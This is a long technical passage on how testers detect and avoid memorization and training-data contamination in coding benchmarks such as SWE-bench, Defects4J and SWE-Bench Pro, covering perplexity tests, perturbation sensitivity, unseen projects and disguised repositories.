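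Recent results for these methods are mixed. Zhou and colleagues tested whether low perplexity could be used to identify benchmark samples that were in StarCoder's training data. They used 1,300 samples, half of them with confirmed copies in that data. Typically, only 40% to 50% of the samples with the lowest perplexity had confirmed copies, which is no better than choosing at random.

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a contest to build better detectors, in which teams could inspect the model's internals. One entry gave less weight to routine code and more to comments, long names and text strings, and used the model's internal activations. Its makers reported an AUC of 0.79 on two StarCoder2 models, meaning that the detector would correctly rank a file from the training data against one from outside it 79% of the time (guessing gives 50%). This accuracy is useful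 for comparing large groups of files, but too low to decide whether a model trained on a particular bug fix.

Even when a detector works, it may be unclear what counts as training data. If a model trained on a copy of a function with renamed variables, a tester might or might not count the original as "seen". *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) tests detectors on such altered copies for this reason.

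Comparing the probabilities of a bug and its fix does not avoid these problems, because correct code is often easier to predict. *Model See, Model Do?* found that the lowest and highest token probabilities favoured the fixed code whether or not the model had trained on it.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

If a model trained on a file containing a whole benchmark, it may have learned the published order of the tasks. A tester can check this by comparing the probability the model gives to the benchmark in its published order with the probabilities it gives to the same tasks in many random orders. Long benchmarks have to be split into sections that fit in the model's prompt.

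If the model has never seen the file and the published order is arbitrary, that order should be no more likely than any other. The *p* formula for negative controls also applies here, with shuffled orders as the controls. If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffled orders, *p* is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 1%. This is stronger evidence than a low NLL because every order contains the same tasks, so easy or repetitive code makes all the orders more likely and can't cause a false alarm.

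The published order has to be arbitrary. If a benchmark lists its tasks by project or date, each task may help the model predict the next one, and the published order will score higher even if the model has never seen it. Shuffling tasks only within each project helps with grouping by project but not with ordering by date.

A negative result is weak evidence that a model has not seen the data. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* cites research by Oren and Meister showing that tests based on probabilities work mainly when the training data contains several copies, and are unreliable when it contains only one. The order test also detects only exposure to the benchmark file. It can't detect familiarity with the project, including fixes that a model learned from the project itself, because Django's repository does not list bugs in the order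 SWE-bench does.

### Measuring sensitivity to small changes

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only the model's answers. They assume that a model relying on memory should do well on the original prompt but suddenly fail after a small change, while a model that understands the task should get worse gradually. To illustrate this, they had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text, adding more and more errors to the prompt. Its performance dropped abruptly on the poem but declined slowly on the BBC text.

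For code, the method works as follows:

1. Make five altered versions of the input, each more heavily changed than the last. If the input is code, rename more of its variables to random names each time. If it is a written task, use paraphrases that are further and further from the original.
2. Ask the model for three answers to the original and to each altered version.
3. Score the answers and average the three scores for each version.
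4. Subtract each average from the one before it. The largest drop is the sensitivity.

If the averages for four versions are 0.90, 0.88, 0.52 and 0.50, the drops are 0.02, 0.36 and 0.02, so the sensitivity is 0.36. Averages of 0.90, 0.77, 0.63 and 0.50 fall by the same total amount, but the sensitivity is only 0.14 because the decline is gradual. (One formula in the paper uses the distance from the correct answer instead of a score. Since a lower distance is better, the subtraction should then be the other way round.)

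Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. Sensitivity was below 0.3 for summarizing code and between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests. It was surprisingly low on two benchmarks that many researchers suspect of contamination. On Defects4J, it was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other bug-fixing benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their fixes, it was below 0.1 for every model, while the other security benchmarks mostly ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. The researchers suggest that the models had learned general patterns from these bugs rather than memorizing them.

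This conclusion assumes that sensitivity measures memory, and there are reasons to doubt that. Djiré and colleagues themselves point out that high sensitivity can also come from a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that only half understands a task may solve it in one form and fail in another, even if it has never seen the task before. Random variable names also remove information that a programmer would use.

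The other benchmarks don't show a clear link between sensitivity and exposure. The paper lists both APPS and CodeContests as part of StarCoder's training data, but StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS and much lower on CodeContests. Among the bug-fixing benchmarks, sensitivity was highest on ConDefects, at about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues found near-copies of only 0.3% of ConDefects tasks in the original StarCoder's data, compared with 100% for QuixBugs, though newer models may have trained on more of ConDefects.

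Chance also raises the score, because the method keeps the largest of several drops. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, regardless of the changes, and the tester marks each answer as right or wrong. With three answers to each of six versions, there is a 96% chance that at least one drop will be 0.33 or more. Repeating the process and averaging the results, as Djiré and colleagues did, makes the score more stable but doesn't remove this bias.

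Low sensitivity is just as ambiguous, because a model scores zero if it fails every version of a task or if it calls every piece of code vulnerable. This could matter for Defects4J, which is difficult for smaller models. In De Koning and colleagues' experiments, StarCoder2 7B fixed only 36 of the bugs, with ten attempts at each. Sensitivity scores are therefore hard to interpret without the model's success rate on the original tasks.

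### When memory makes answers more stable

A model may also remember something so well that small changes make no difference. Djiré and colleagues suggest this could explain their results for Defects4J and CVEFixes, because a model trained on many copies of the same code may learn to tolerate small differences from it.

In *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) base a detector on the opposite assumption. They add unused variables, loops that never run and debugging messages to a piece of code, or rename its variables, and ask the model to complete it. They treat completions that stay close to the original as a sign that the model trained on the code, and train a classifier on such signs using code known to be in the training data. On Code Llama 7B, they report an AUC up to 102% higher than that of earlier methods.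 Because an AUC can't exceed 1, at least one of those methods must have scored below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

Djiré and colleagues take a stable answer as a sign of understanding, while Jiang and colleagues take it as a sign of memory. Either can be right, depending on how well the model remembers the code, so stability alone doesn't support either explanation.

Another group of researchers avoided this problem by treating memorization as a hypothesis test. They assumed that the model had not memorized a fix, then looked for events that would be very unlikely if that were true. One such event is that the model's fix exactly matches the developers' own. The other is that the model still writes the original fix after the researchers have changed the buggy code so much that this fix should no longer be the answer.

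The researchers tested this on Defects4J and, for comparison, on GitBug-Java, which the models were unlikely to have trained on. On Defects4J, 79% of GPT-3.5's correct fixes and 87% of CodeLlama-7B's exactly matched the developers' own. Some of these matches may be luck, so the results after the code had changed are more convincing. GPT-3.5 still wrote the exact original fix for 82% of bugs, and CodeLlama-7B did so for 88%. The researchers conclude that the models had very likely memorized these fixes. They also found that existing detection methods mostly had an AUC below 0.5 on this task.

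Given these results, low sensitivity on Defects4J is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that keeps writing a remembered fix however the prompt changes will also have low sensitivity. If the tester compares each answer with the original fix, as one of Djiré and colleagues' formulas does, a model that ignores the new variable names and writes the old ones gets a perfect score every time.

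De Koning and colleagues looked for memorization by combining small code changes with negative log-likelihood (NLL). They rewrote the buggy functions in Defects4J without changing their behavior, for example by replacing variable names with synonyms or turning `for` loops into `while` loops. All seven models then fixed fewer bugs, with average drops from 4 points for GPT-4o to 16 for Llama 3.1 8B. On GitBug-Java, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did about equally well on the original and rewritten code. This fits the idea that the models remembered Defects4J, but they could fix only 37 and 17 of the GitBug-Java bugs, respectively. The models may also have seen these bugs in training, since the bugs date from January to October 2023 and the paper puts the models' training cutoffs in October and November 2023.

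The team also exaggerated the drops for weaker models by keeping, for each model, only the bugs it had fixed at least once in ten attempts at the original version. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing each bug in either version. It will fix about 65% of the bugs at least once, and its average success rate on those will be about 15%. Its success rate on the rewritten versions will still be 10%, a drop of about 5 points that isn't caused by memory.

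For the four open models, the team compared the drops in success with the NLL of the original files. The drops were largest for the fifth of the bugs whose code the model predicted most confidently, as one would expect if it had memorized that code. But for three of the models, the drops grew again for the least predictable code, which the models were unlikely to have memorized. Among the more predictable half of the bugs, the correlations between NLL and the change in success were modest, between 0.17 and 0.40. Differences in difficulty could also explain the larger drops for predictable code, because easy bugs may have more predictable code and a model that usually fixes a bug has more room to get worse.

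A tester who wants to use small changes to the prompt should therefore first try them on a model with public training data, comparing code from that data with equally difficult code from outside it. This shows whether that model's answers are more or less sensitive to the changes when it has seen the code before, although a commercial model may behave differently. For the commercial model, reading the answers to the altered prompts is better than relying on the score. If an answer contains an unusual variable name that is no longer in the prompt, the name probably came from the training data.

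## Choosing projects the model has not seen

Testers can avoid much of the problem of memory by using material that was not in the model's training data. There are four main sources, which differ in how much prior knowledge they remove:

| Source | Item recall | Project familiarity | Main cost | How long it stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New issues in old projects | Removed, if the fix is newer than the model | Not removed | Low, since scripts can collect the issues | Often only until the next model |
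| Obscure public projects | Reduced | Reduced | Low, but many have few tests | Unknown, since models may already have trained on them |
| Private code | Removed | Removed, apart from any public code inside it | High, and outsiders can't check the test | Until someone publishes it or a company trains on it |
| Code written for the test | Removed | Removed only if the whole project is new | High, if experienced developers write it | The same as for private code |

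### New issues in old projects

LiveCodeBench, first released in 2024, popularized this approach for short programming problems. It collects problems from coding contests and records when each was published, so a tester can score a model using only those published after its training cutoff. Contest problems don't belong to a software project, so a model's familiarity with particular projects hardly matters.

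SWE-rebench does the same with real projects, where familiarity does matter. It collects GitHub issues with the pull requests that resolved them, filters them for quality and difficulty, and turns each pair into a runnable task. By June 2026, the collection had 860 Python tasks, sorted by month (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench-leaderboard*). On the 57 tasks from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with a resolve rate of 65.3% and GPT-5.2 second with 64.4% (SWE-rebench, 2026). With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a margin of error of about 12 points. SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches, including one with 110 tasks from March to May (AI-Radar, *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*).

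In a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, an agent builds the environment for each task and runs the tests to confirm that the fix works, with no human check (*SWE-bench Goes Live!*, 2025). Microsoft's project page, *SWE-bench-Live*, describes a plan to add tasks every month. Models did much worse on these tasks than on older benchmarks, especially when the codebase was large or the fix changed several files. Tasks like those are harder anyway, so the lower scores don't show how much the models' memory had helped on the older benchmarks.

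A model can be familiar with a project even when the issue it is given is new. If someone reports a new bug in how Django validates usernames, the model can't have learned the fix in training, but it may have learned where the validation pattern is, which parts of Django use it and how the developers usually test such code. In a private project, the model would have to find all this out.

The solution to a task may also have been public long before the fix was merged. A pull request merged in 2026 can resolve an issue from 2019 whose discussion already contains a working patch. Testers should therefore date a task by when its solution first appeared publicly in any form.

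The end date of a model's training data is also hard to know, because companies continue to train models after pretraining, often on bug-fixing tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) offers 32,079 such tasks from 3,617 repositories for training as well as testing. A company could train a model on newer tasks like these and still publish the cutoff of the pretraining data, or update the model without changing its name.

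SWE-rebench uses a model's release date instead of its published training cutoff. It marks a score as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model's release. Under this rule, the version of GPT-5.4 dated March 5, 2026 gets that mark on the February tasks, even if its training data ends much earlier. The rule is strict but easy to apply, provided the tester uses a fixed, dated version of the model. It also requires new tasks for every new model.

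### Obscure public projects

A little-known project has fewer copies, tutorials and forum answers, so a model probably knows less about it. Models without access to the code, for example, got few details right about the little-known projects in SWE-QA-Pro. But an obscure project can still be in the training data, because large code collections also include less popular repositories.

A project's number of GitHub stars is an unreliable guide to what a model knows about it. A project with 20 stars may be a renamed fork of a famous one or contain files copied from it. It may also be an add-on for Django, so that much of what the model needs to know is about Django. Before using such a project, a tester should find out which code it copied and which frameworks it depends on.

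### Private code and restrictive licences

The best-known test on private code is part of SWE-Bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. The team keeps these tasks secret so that it can check later whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones.
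- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases, which the team bought from startups. It publishes the scores but not the code.

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to keep the code out of commercial training data. The protection is weak. *AgentSeal* found text from many of the gold patches in other public repositories. A licence also doesn't stop a model from learning about a project from articles and forum posts, and one of the 11 public projects is Ansible, a very widely used tool for setting up servers.

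The commercial set offers much better protection, though private code uses public libraries and may contain copied open-source code. Running the test also sends parts of the code to the companies that host the models. Deng and colleagues analyzed only the public set in detail, to avoid leaking the commercial one.

The table compares scores on the public and commercial sets. The public-set scores come from Scale Labs' leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*. The commercial-set scores come from Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, which copied them from Scale's other leaderboard in September 2026. Scale has not published scores for the held-out set.

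| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 14.9% | 26.9 |

Companies that use their own agent software report higher scores on the public set, up to 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. Dan and colleagues tested 11 systems on the repaired version of that set, and the systems resolved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the tasks.

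Morph concludes that the commercial scores, rather than the public ones, predict how a model will do on a company's private code. They are probably the better guide, but the difference between the two scores does not measure how much a model has memorized. GPT-5's 27-point difference comes mostly from changed settings. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that at the benchmark's launch in September 2025, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial set, a difference of only 8 points. Scale later published a higher public score for GPT-5 with reasoning effort set to high, but the table still uses the commercial score from the launch.

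The first four rows are easier to compare because Scale ran these models with the same agent program on both sets, but the margins of error are wide. Combining the published margins gives a difference of 15.7 ± 7 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.8 ± 7 for Claude Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 may not have done worse on the private code. The startups' code may also be harder or easier to work on than the public projects for reasons unrelated to what the models remember.

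### OpenAI's retraction

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this rise came from a change in Scale's settings rather than from better models. The change raised GPT-5's score from about 23% to 41.8%, which is about a third of the total increase.

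OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because tasks were faulty, not because models had memorized them. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents that could run the code then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). From these two figures, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

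Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass, but most had tests that demanded unstated details or contradicted the description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue, where the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

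OpenAI's figures suggest that models passed some of these tasks. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was weak tests. About another 25% had faults that could make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of those could have scored at most about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least 5% of the benchmark, or about 37 tasks, despite such faults. It may have remembered the missing details, looked them up or guessed them.

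A separate audit of all the public tasks, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. Keeping solutions secret does not prevent such faults, so tests on private code need the same checks.

### Documents written for the test

Researchers have commissioned large amounts of new text for tests of reading comprehension. For *REPLIQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), a company hired 80 to 90 people to write roughly 18,000 documents on invented people, places and events. One document describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. Other workers wrote five questions about each document and answered them using only the text.

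By design, the question writers saw only an automatic summary of the document, so about 20% of their questions have no answer in the text. A model that answers such a question instead of calling it unanswerable must be guessing or using something other than the document.

Each document is about 1,000 words and took 60 to 90 minutes to write and annotate. The workers received a total of about 620 rupees (roughly $7) per document, not counting the company's fee. Hiring experienced programmers would cost far more.

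Monteiro and colleagues divided the documents into five parts and released them over a year to delay the risk that models would train on them. They considered the first part leaked as soon as they had sent it to outside companies to test those companies' models. The last part came out in June 2025, so current models may have trained on all five.

Every model did worse on the invented documents than on TriviaQA, an older test based on Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that the models had relied on memory for TriviaQA. That is plausible, but the tests also differ in other ways. The main score is recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. Recall tends to be lower when the reference answers are longer.

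### Code written for the test

For code, researchers more often commission new tasks in existing projects. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had experienced engineers write and solve 100 tasks. The engineers could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, and the team keeps 76 of the tasks secret. The team also compared the tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates.

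These precautions make it very unlikely that a model recalls the tasks themselves, but it can still be familiar with the projects, since 98 of the tasks are changes to unmodified open-source projects. Although the subtitle describes the codebases as unfamiliar, Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the code is probably in the training data, and they describe the benchmark as testing "problem solving in familiar-looking code".

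One task is based on about 250 lines of unpublished code that its author added to SQLAlchemy, a database library. Testers can use the same method to ask about code that is new to every model within a project of realistic size, though a model may still know the code around it.

Language models can also write the tasks, or even whole projects. *SWE-Future* (2026) describes a method that predicts what kinds of work a project will need next and creates tasks to match. It also mentions SWE-Playground, which generates entire projects, including the tasks, tests and solutions. Generating a project this way is the closest counterpart in code to the invented documents, and it is much cheaper than hiring programmers. But a model tends to choose common names and structures, so another model may be able to guess much of the project without seeing it.

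A small project written to order also differs from a real one. A 2,000-line project fits entirely in the prompt, whereas in codebases as large as those in SWE-bench the agent has to search for the relevant part. A project that one author writes in a week won't have the half-finished migrations, outdated comments and unwritten rules that make old projects difficult. Vrdoljak and colleagues consider unwritten rules a fair source of difficulty if someone can discover them from the code. They turned down several proposals because the task or the project was too small.

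A small project is therefore suitable for testing whether a model can read and explain code it has never seen, but it is a much weaker test of whether the model can navigate a large codebase. Having several programmers build the project in stages, with changing requirements, would make it more realistic but also more expensive.

### Other reasons for a difference in scores

When a model does worse on an unseen project than on a famous one, memory is only one possible reason.

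**Difficulty.** Dan and colleagues ran three models in three agent programs on the same 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 0.3% for the agent program. A slightly harder set of tasks can therefore easily hide an effect of memory or be mistaken for one. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines, while the average fix in SWE-Bench Pro changes 107 lines in four files. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between the best models' 2025 scores, which were over 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 23% on SWE-Bench Pro.

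The age, style and programming language of the code also affect how hard it is for a model. New code may use library versions released after the model's training, which makes it harder even when the task doesn't require knowledge of the project. Code that a startup wrote recently with AI help may be easier, because it looks like what a model would write. Scale Labs found that models generally did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript.

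Famous projects usually have better documentation and clearer comments than private ones, which help even a model that has never seen the project. Scale Labs found that on some projects every model resolved less than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models resolved more than half. It suggests documentation quality as one of the reasons.

**Task descriptions.** A longer description usually gives more help. SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each issue and often gives the names the tests expect. Half of the descriptions in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* have fewer than 148 words, for changes that are typically much larger.

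In a task from vuls, a security scanner, the tests required an app to appear as "Sample", but the description left out the rule for removing the ending ".app". No model solved the task in Dan and colleagues' original runs. After they added the missing rule, all five systems they ran solved it. Tests that depend on a detail missing from the description also exaggerate the effect of memory, because a model may recall that detail in a famous project but can only guess it in a private one.

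**Test settings.** Kimi K2.5 resolved 37.9% of SWE-rebench's January tasks and 58.5% of the February ones. Between the two sets, the benchmark's makers removed an 80-step limit and started to supply the names of some functions that the tests call. The agent program can also matter more than it did for Dan and colleagues. CAIS found that GPT-5.4 mini resolved 38.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks using only a command line and 50.7% using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

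### Matching seen and unseen projects

Suppose a model has no memory of either a famous project or a private one, and solves 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones in both. If the famous project has 80 easy and 20 hard tasks, the model scores 80% on it. If the private project has 30 easy and 70 hard tasks, the model scores 55%. The 25-point gap disappears if the tester compares easy tasks with easy and hard with hard, or picks the same number of easy tasks and the same number of hard tasks from each project.

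Real tasks don't come with labels, so the tester has to match them on features that affect difficulty:

1. Choose several projects of each kind, with the same programming language and similar size, age and purpose. With one project on each side, any peculiarity of either project looks like an effect of memory. Even a large benchmark can have this problem if most of its tasks come from a few projects, as in SWE-bench Verified.
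2. Start with the unseen tasks, which are usually scarcer. For each one, look for a task in a famous project with a similar number of changed lines and files, a description of similar length, and the same kind of work, such as a bug fix or a new feature.
3. Check whether both descriptions give similar hints, such as file names or error messages, and whether the relevant code has similar documentation.
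4. Ask two programmers who know neither project to estimate how long each task would take. They should not know which project the tester considers unseen.
5. Check the tests on both sides by the same rules, and repair or drop the faulty tasks. This takes time. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each.
6. Run all the tasks with the same agent program, time limit and reasoning effort.
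7. Report the typical values of each feature for both groups, along with the number of tasks that had no match.

For questions about how code works, the tester can instead match the number of files needed to answer, the length of the relevant functions and the type of question.

Matching tasks on how often models solve them can hide the effect of prior knowledge. If memory makes a hard task in Django as easy for the model as a simple task in a private project, matching on success will pair the two. Their scores will then be equal, and memory will seem to have made no difference.

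Even careful matching leaves some unmeasured differences in difficulty. Testing several models on both groups of tasks can correct for some of them if the models differ in what they know about the projects.

### Checking that a project is really unknown

A private repository may once have been public, or an employee may have posted parts of it on a forum. The first step is therefore to ask the owners about the project's history, earlier names and use of outside code. The tester can then search the web, code-hosting sites and package registries for the project's name and a few dozen distinctive lines. Lines that would reveal a test answer are best left out, because searching for them sends them to another company.

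The next step is to ask the model about hard-to-guess details of the project without showing it the code. Some of the questions should be multiple choice, since a model may recognize a name that it can't recall. The tester could write 50 questions that each offer one real function name and three invented names in the same style. A model that guesses will get 12 or 13 right on average, and 19 or more about 3% of the time.

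If the real names sound more natural than the alternatives, a model could beat chance without having seen the project. To check for this, the tester can give the same questions to a few programmers who have never seen the project. The tester should also write similar questions about a famous project. If the model does no better than chance on those either, the questions are too hard to detect prior knowledge, and a low score on the private project is little evidence that the model has not seen it.

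These checks also expose the project to the company that runs the model. The tester should therefore get a written agreement beforehand that the company won't train on the data, and ask only about parts of the code that the main test doesn't use. For a test that will run for years, it makes sense to follow Monteiro and colleagues by dividing the material into several parts, using one at a time and treating each as exposed after its first use.

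## Renaming and rewriting a known project

A famous project and an unseen one may differ in difficulty even when a tester matches their tasks carefully. To avoid this problem, the tester can disguise the famous project by changing its names, layout or wording without changing its behavior. The tester can then compare a model's results on the same bugs, with the same tests, in the original and disguised versions.

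The method assumes that a model's recall depends on familiar cues. A model that has memorized where Django checks usernames will go straight to `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. If the tester changes that path to `portal/extras/identity/checkers.py`, the model has to search for the code. Such changes remove only part of the model's advantage, because other cues remain. When it opens the file, the model may still recognize the username pattern and recall that the fix replaced `$` with `\Z`.

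### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a project

Chen and colleagues, who also ran the staged reveal with human judges, built a system called SchrodingerRepo that disguises the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It makes four kinds of changes, which the team calls levels:

1. A language model rewrites the issue in different words and a different order, leaving out names that the task doesn't need. A second model checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
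2. The project's own files, modules, classes, functions and variables get new names. The system splits each name into words and replaces each word the same way everywhere. `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and other names containing `Query` get `Ledger` too. Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries stay the same.
3. The functions, classes and methods in a file appear in a different order. The system works out which definitions have to come before others, then picks at random from the orders that still work.
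4. An agent rewrites the code near the fix so that it does the same thing in a different way.

To save time and money, the third and fourth levels change only the files or passages that the gold patch affects.

The renaming leaves the project's files unchanged. Instead, a translator handles everything that passes between the agent and the project. When the agent asks to open a file by its new name, the translator substitutes the real name, runs the command on the original project and puts the new names into the output before the agent sees it. It translates the agent's edits back to the original names so the usual SWE-bench tests can grade them. It records each substitution and reverses only those it has made, so it doesn't alter other text that contains the same words.

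The translator could fail when the agent searches for part of a name. A search for `Ledg`, for example, has no match in the original files, so it will fail unless the translator can handle fragments. This failure could be mistaken for the agent being unable to use what it remembers of the project. Changing the names in the files themselves avoids the problem, but the tester then has to rename everything in the tests too.

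Reordering and rewriting change the files, so Chen and colleagues run the project's tests on every altered version. Tests that passed before must still pass. Tests for the bug must still fail, which rules out rewrites that fix the bug by accident. Reviewers also compared 100 randomly chosen tasks at each level with the originals.

If the tester changes only the files in the gold patch, an agent that can list recent changes with `git diff` might discover exactly which files need fixing. The tester can prevent this by replacing the version history with a single commit after changing the files.

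### How much the scores fell

The team tested four models with a simple agent program on three disguised versions of each task and averaged the results. The table shows the original resolve rates and how many percentage points each change lowered them.

| Model | Tasks | Original | Reworded issue | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 500 | 44.6% | 0 | −7.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −8.4 |
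| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 46.8% | 0 | −6.4 | −3.4 | −2.2 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 500 | 72.8% | −2.0 | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 | 56.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | −14.4 |

Chen and colleagues summarize the effect as a drop of 6.0 to 14.4 points. The 14.4 is Gemini's result and is not comparable with the rest, because they tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of recall in the staged reveal. The models tested on all 500 tasks dropped by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

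Renaming alone lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four changes together, and it accounted for a little over half of the total drop in GPT-5.4-mini's score. Rewording the issue had almost no effect. This doesn't rule out memory of the issues, because the project's real names were still in the code and could trigger the same memories.

The agents also took between 62% and 116% more actions on the disguised projects. For the two models that the paper analyzes in detail, 82% and 84% of the extra actions were exploration, which includes moving around the project, searching, reading files and running small experiments. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents had to rebuild knowledge they would otherwise have had from the start. That is plausible, but agents always spend much of their time exploring, so these figures would be more informative if compared with the share of exploration in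 ordinary runs. The extra actions may also have lowered the scores directly, since each run was limited to 250 actions and DeepSeek was already averaging 100.

In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions to fix a bug in the original project and 217 to arrive at the same fix in the disguised one. Django gives some database fields a method called `get_FOO_display`, where `FOO` is the field's name, and the bug was that this method replaced one that the user had written. In the original project, the agent listed the files, searched for the method's name in `django/db/models/` and found the right file at once. In the disguised project, that file was `storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py`. The agent went through the folders, source files, tests and configuration, and built a small example to confirm that it had found the right method. This is an extreme case, because the average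 number of actions at most roughly doubled.

Chen and colleagues also disguised three projects from SWE-QA and asked 144 questions about how they work. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 out of 100, and it took 18% more actions. DeepSeek's score hardly changed, from 72.97 to 72.42, but it took 43% more actions. (The paper's conclusion gives DeepSeek's drop as 0.75, but the table shows 0.55.) DeepSeek may have made up for the missing cues by exploring more. SWE-QA's total scores include relevance and clarity, which a disguise is unlikely to affect, so they may understate the drop in correctness.

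### Whether the disguise itself adds difficulty

The main objection to these results is that a disguise could make a task harder even for a model that remembers nothing. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, which are newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

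The evidence for this is weak. The 17.27% score comes from a single model solving 19 of 110 tasks, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score of 46.8% by 11.2 points, or 24% of the tasks it had solved. If the disguise made the new tasks harder to the same degree, the model would lose four or five of its 19 solved tasks, and random variation could easily mask a loss that small. The result makes a very large increase in difficulty unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

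The number of actions is better evidence for the team's conclusion because every task contributes to it, solved or not. The disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's average number of actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified (from 11.3 to 19.8) but by only 8% on the new tasks (from 15.8 to 17.1). One would expect this if the model had been taking shortcuts on the older tasks. But the two sets come from different projects, and renaming may matter less in some of them for reasons unrelated to memory.

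The new tasks are also an imperfect control because a new issue can come from a project the model already knows. Renaming such a project should remove that familiarity and lower the score. The score did not change, which could mean that the model knew little about these projects, or that on SWE-bench Verified it relied more on recalling specific items than on knowing the projects. Chen and colleagues do report that the number of actions rose more for old and widely used projects, but give no figures.

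A program can become harder to work on even if its behaviour stays the same. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the projects in SWE-bench Verified to make them harder to understand. They routed each import through a chain of four extra files, renamed the file that needed fixing and put near-copies next to it, and moved constants into separate data files. The programs still passed their tests, but the average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, a bigger drop than any in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models could no longer use what they remembered of the projects, but anyone would find it harder to pick the right file from several near-copies.

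Disguising a project can also remove information that a newcomer would use, as a study of financial texts shows. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, asked GPT-4o-mini to predict from transcripts of companies' conference calls whether their credit ratings would fall. The calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so its training data did not include the outcomes. Its predictions were still worse when the researchers hid names and numbers. They point out that 10,000 layoffs mean something different at a struggling retailer than at a profitable technology company. Similarly, the filename `validators.py` helps a programmer who has never seen Django.

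Other evidence suggests that the form of the code matters less. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), AI agents made tidier or messier versions of six projects without changing what the programs did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well on 33 tasks in both versions, but used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on the tidier code. Three of the projects were private, so memory can't explain the results there. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells a tool for finding messy code, so they had no obvious reason to prefer a result of no difference. But they did not systematically rename everything, so the study provides little evidence about that change, which did the most damage in SchrodingerRepo.

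### Results from other disguised code

Renaming had much less effect in the Defects4J experiments of De Koning and colleagues, where new names alone rarely lowered the success rate for most models. The change most consistently linked to failure was turning an `else if` into an `if` nested inside an `else`. The difference probably comes from the tasks. De Koning and colleagues put the faulty function in the prompt and used synonyms as the new names, while Chen and colleagues' agents had to find the faulty code in a large project, where names are often the best guide. New names therefore seem to interfere more with finding code than with repairing it, which fits the amount of extra exploration.

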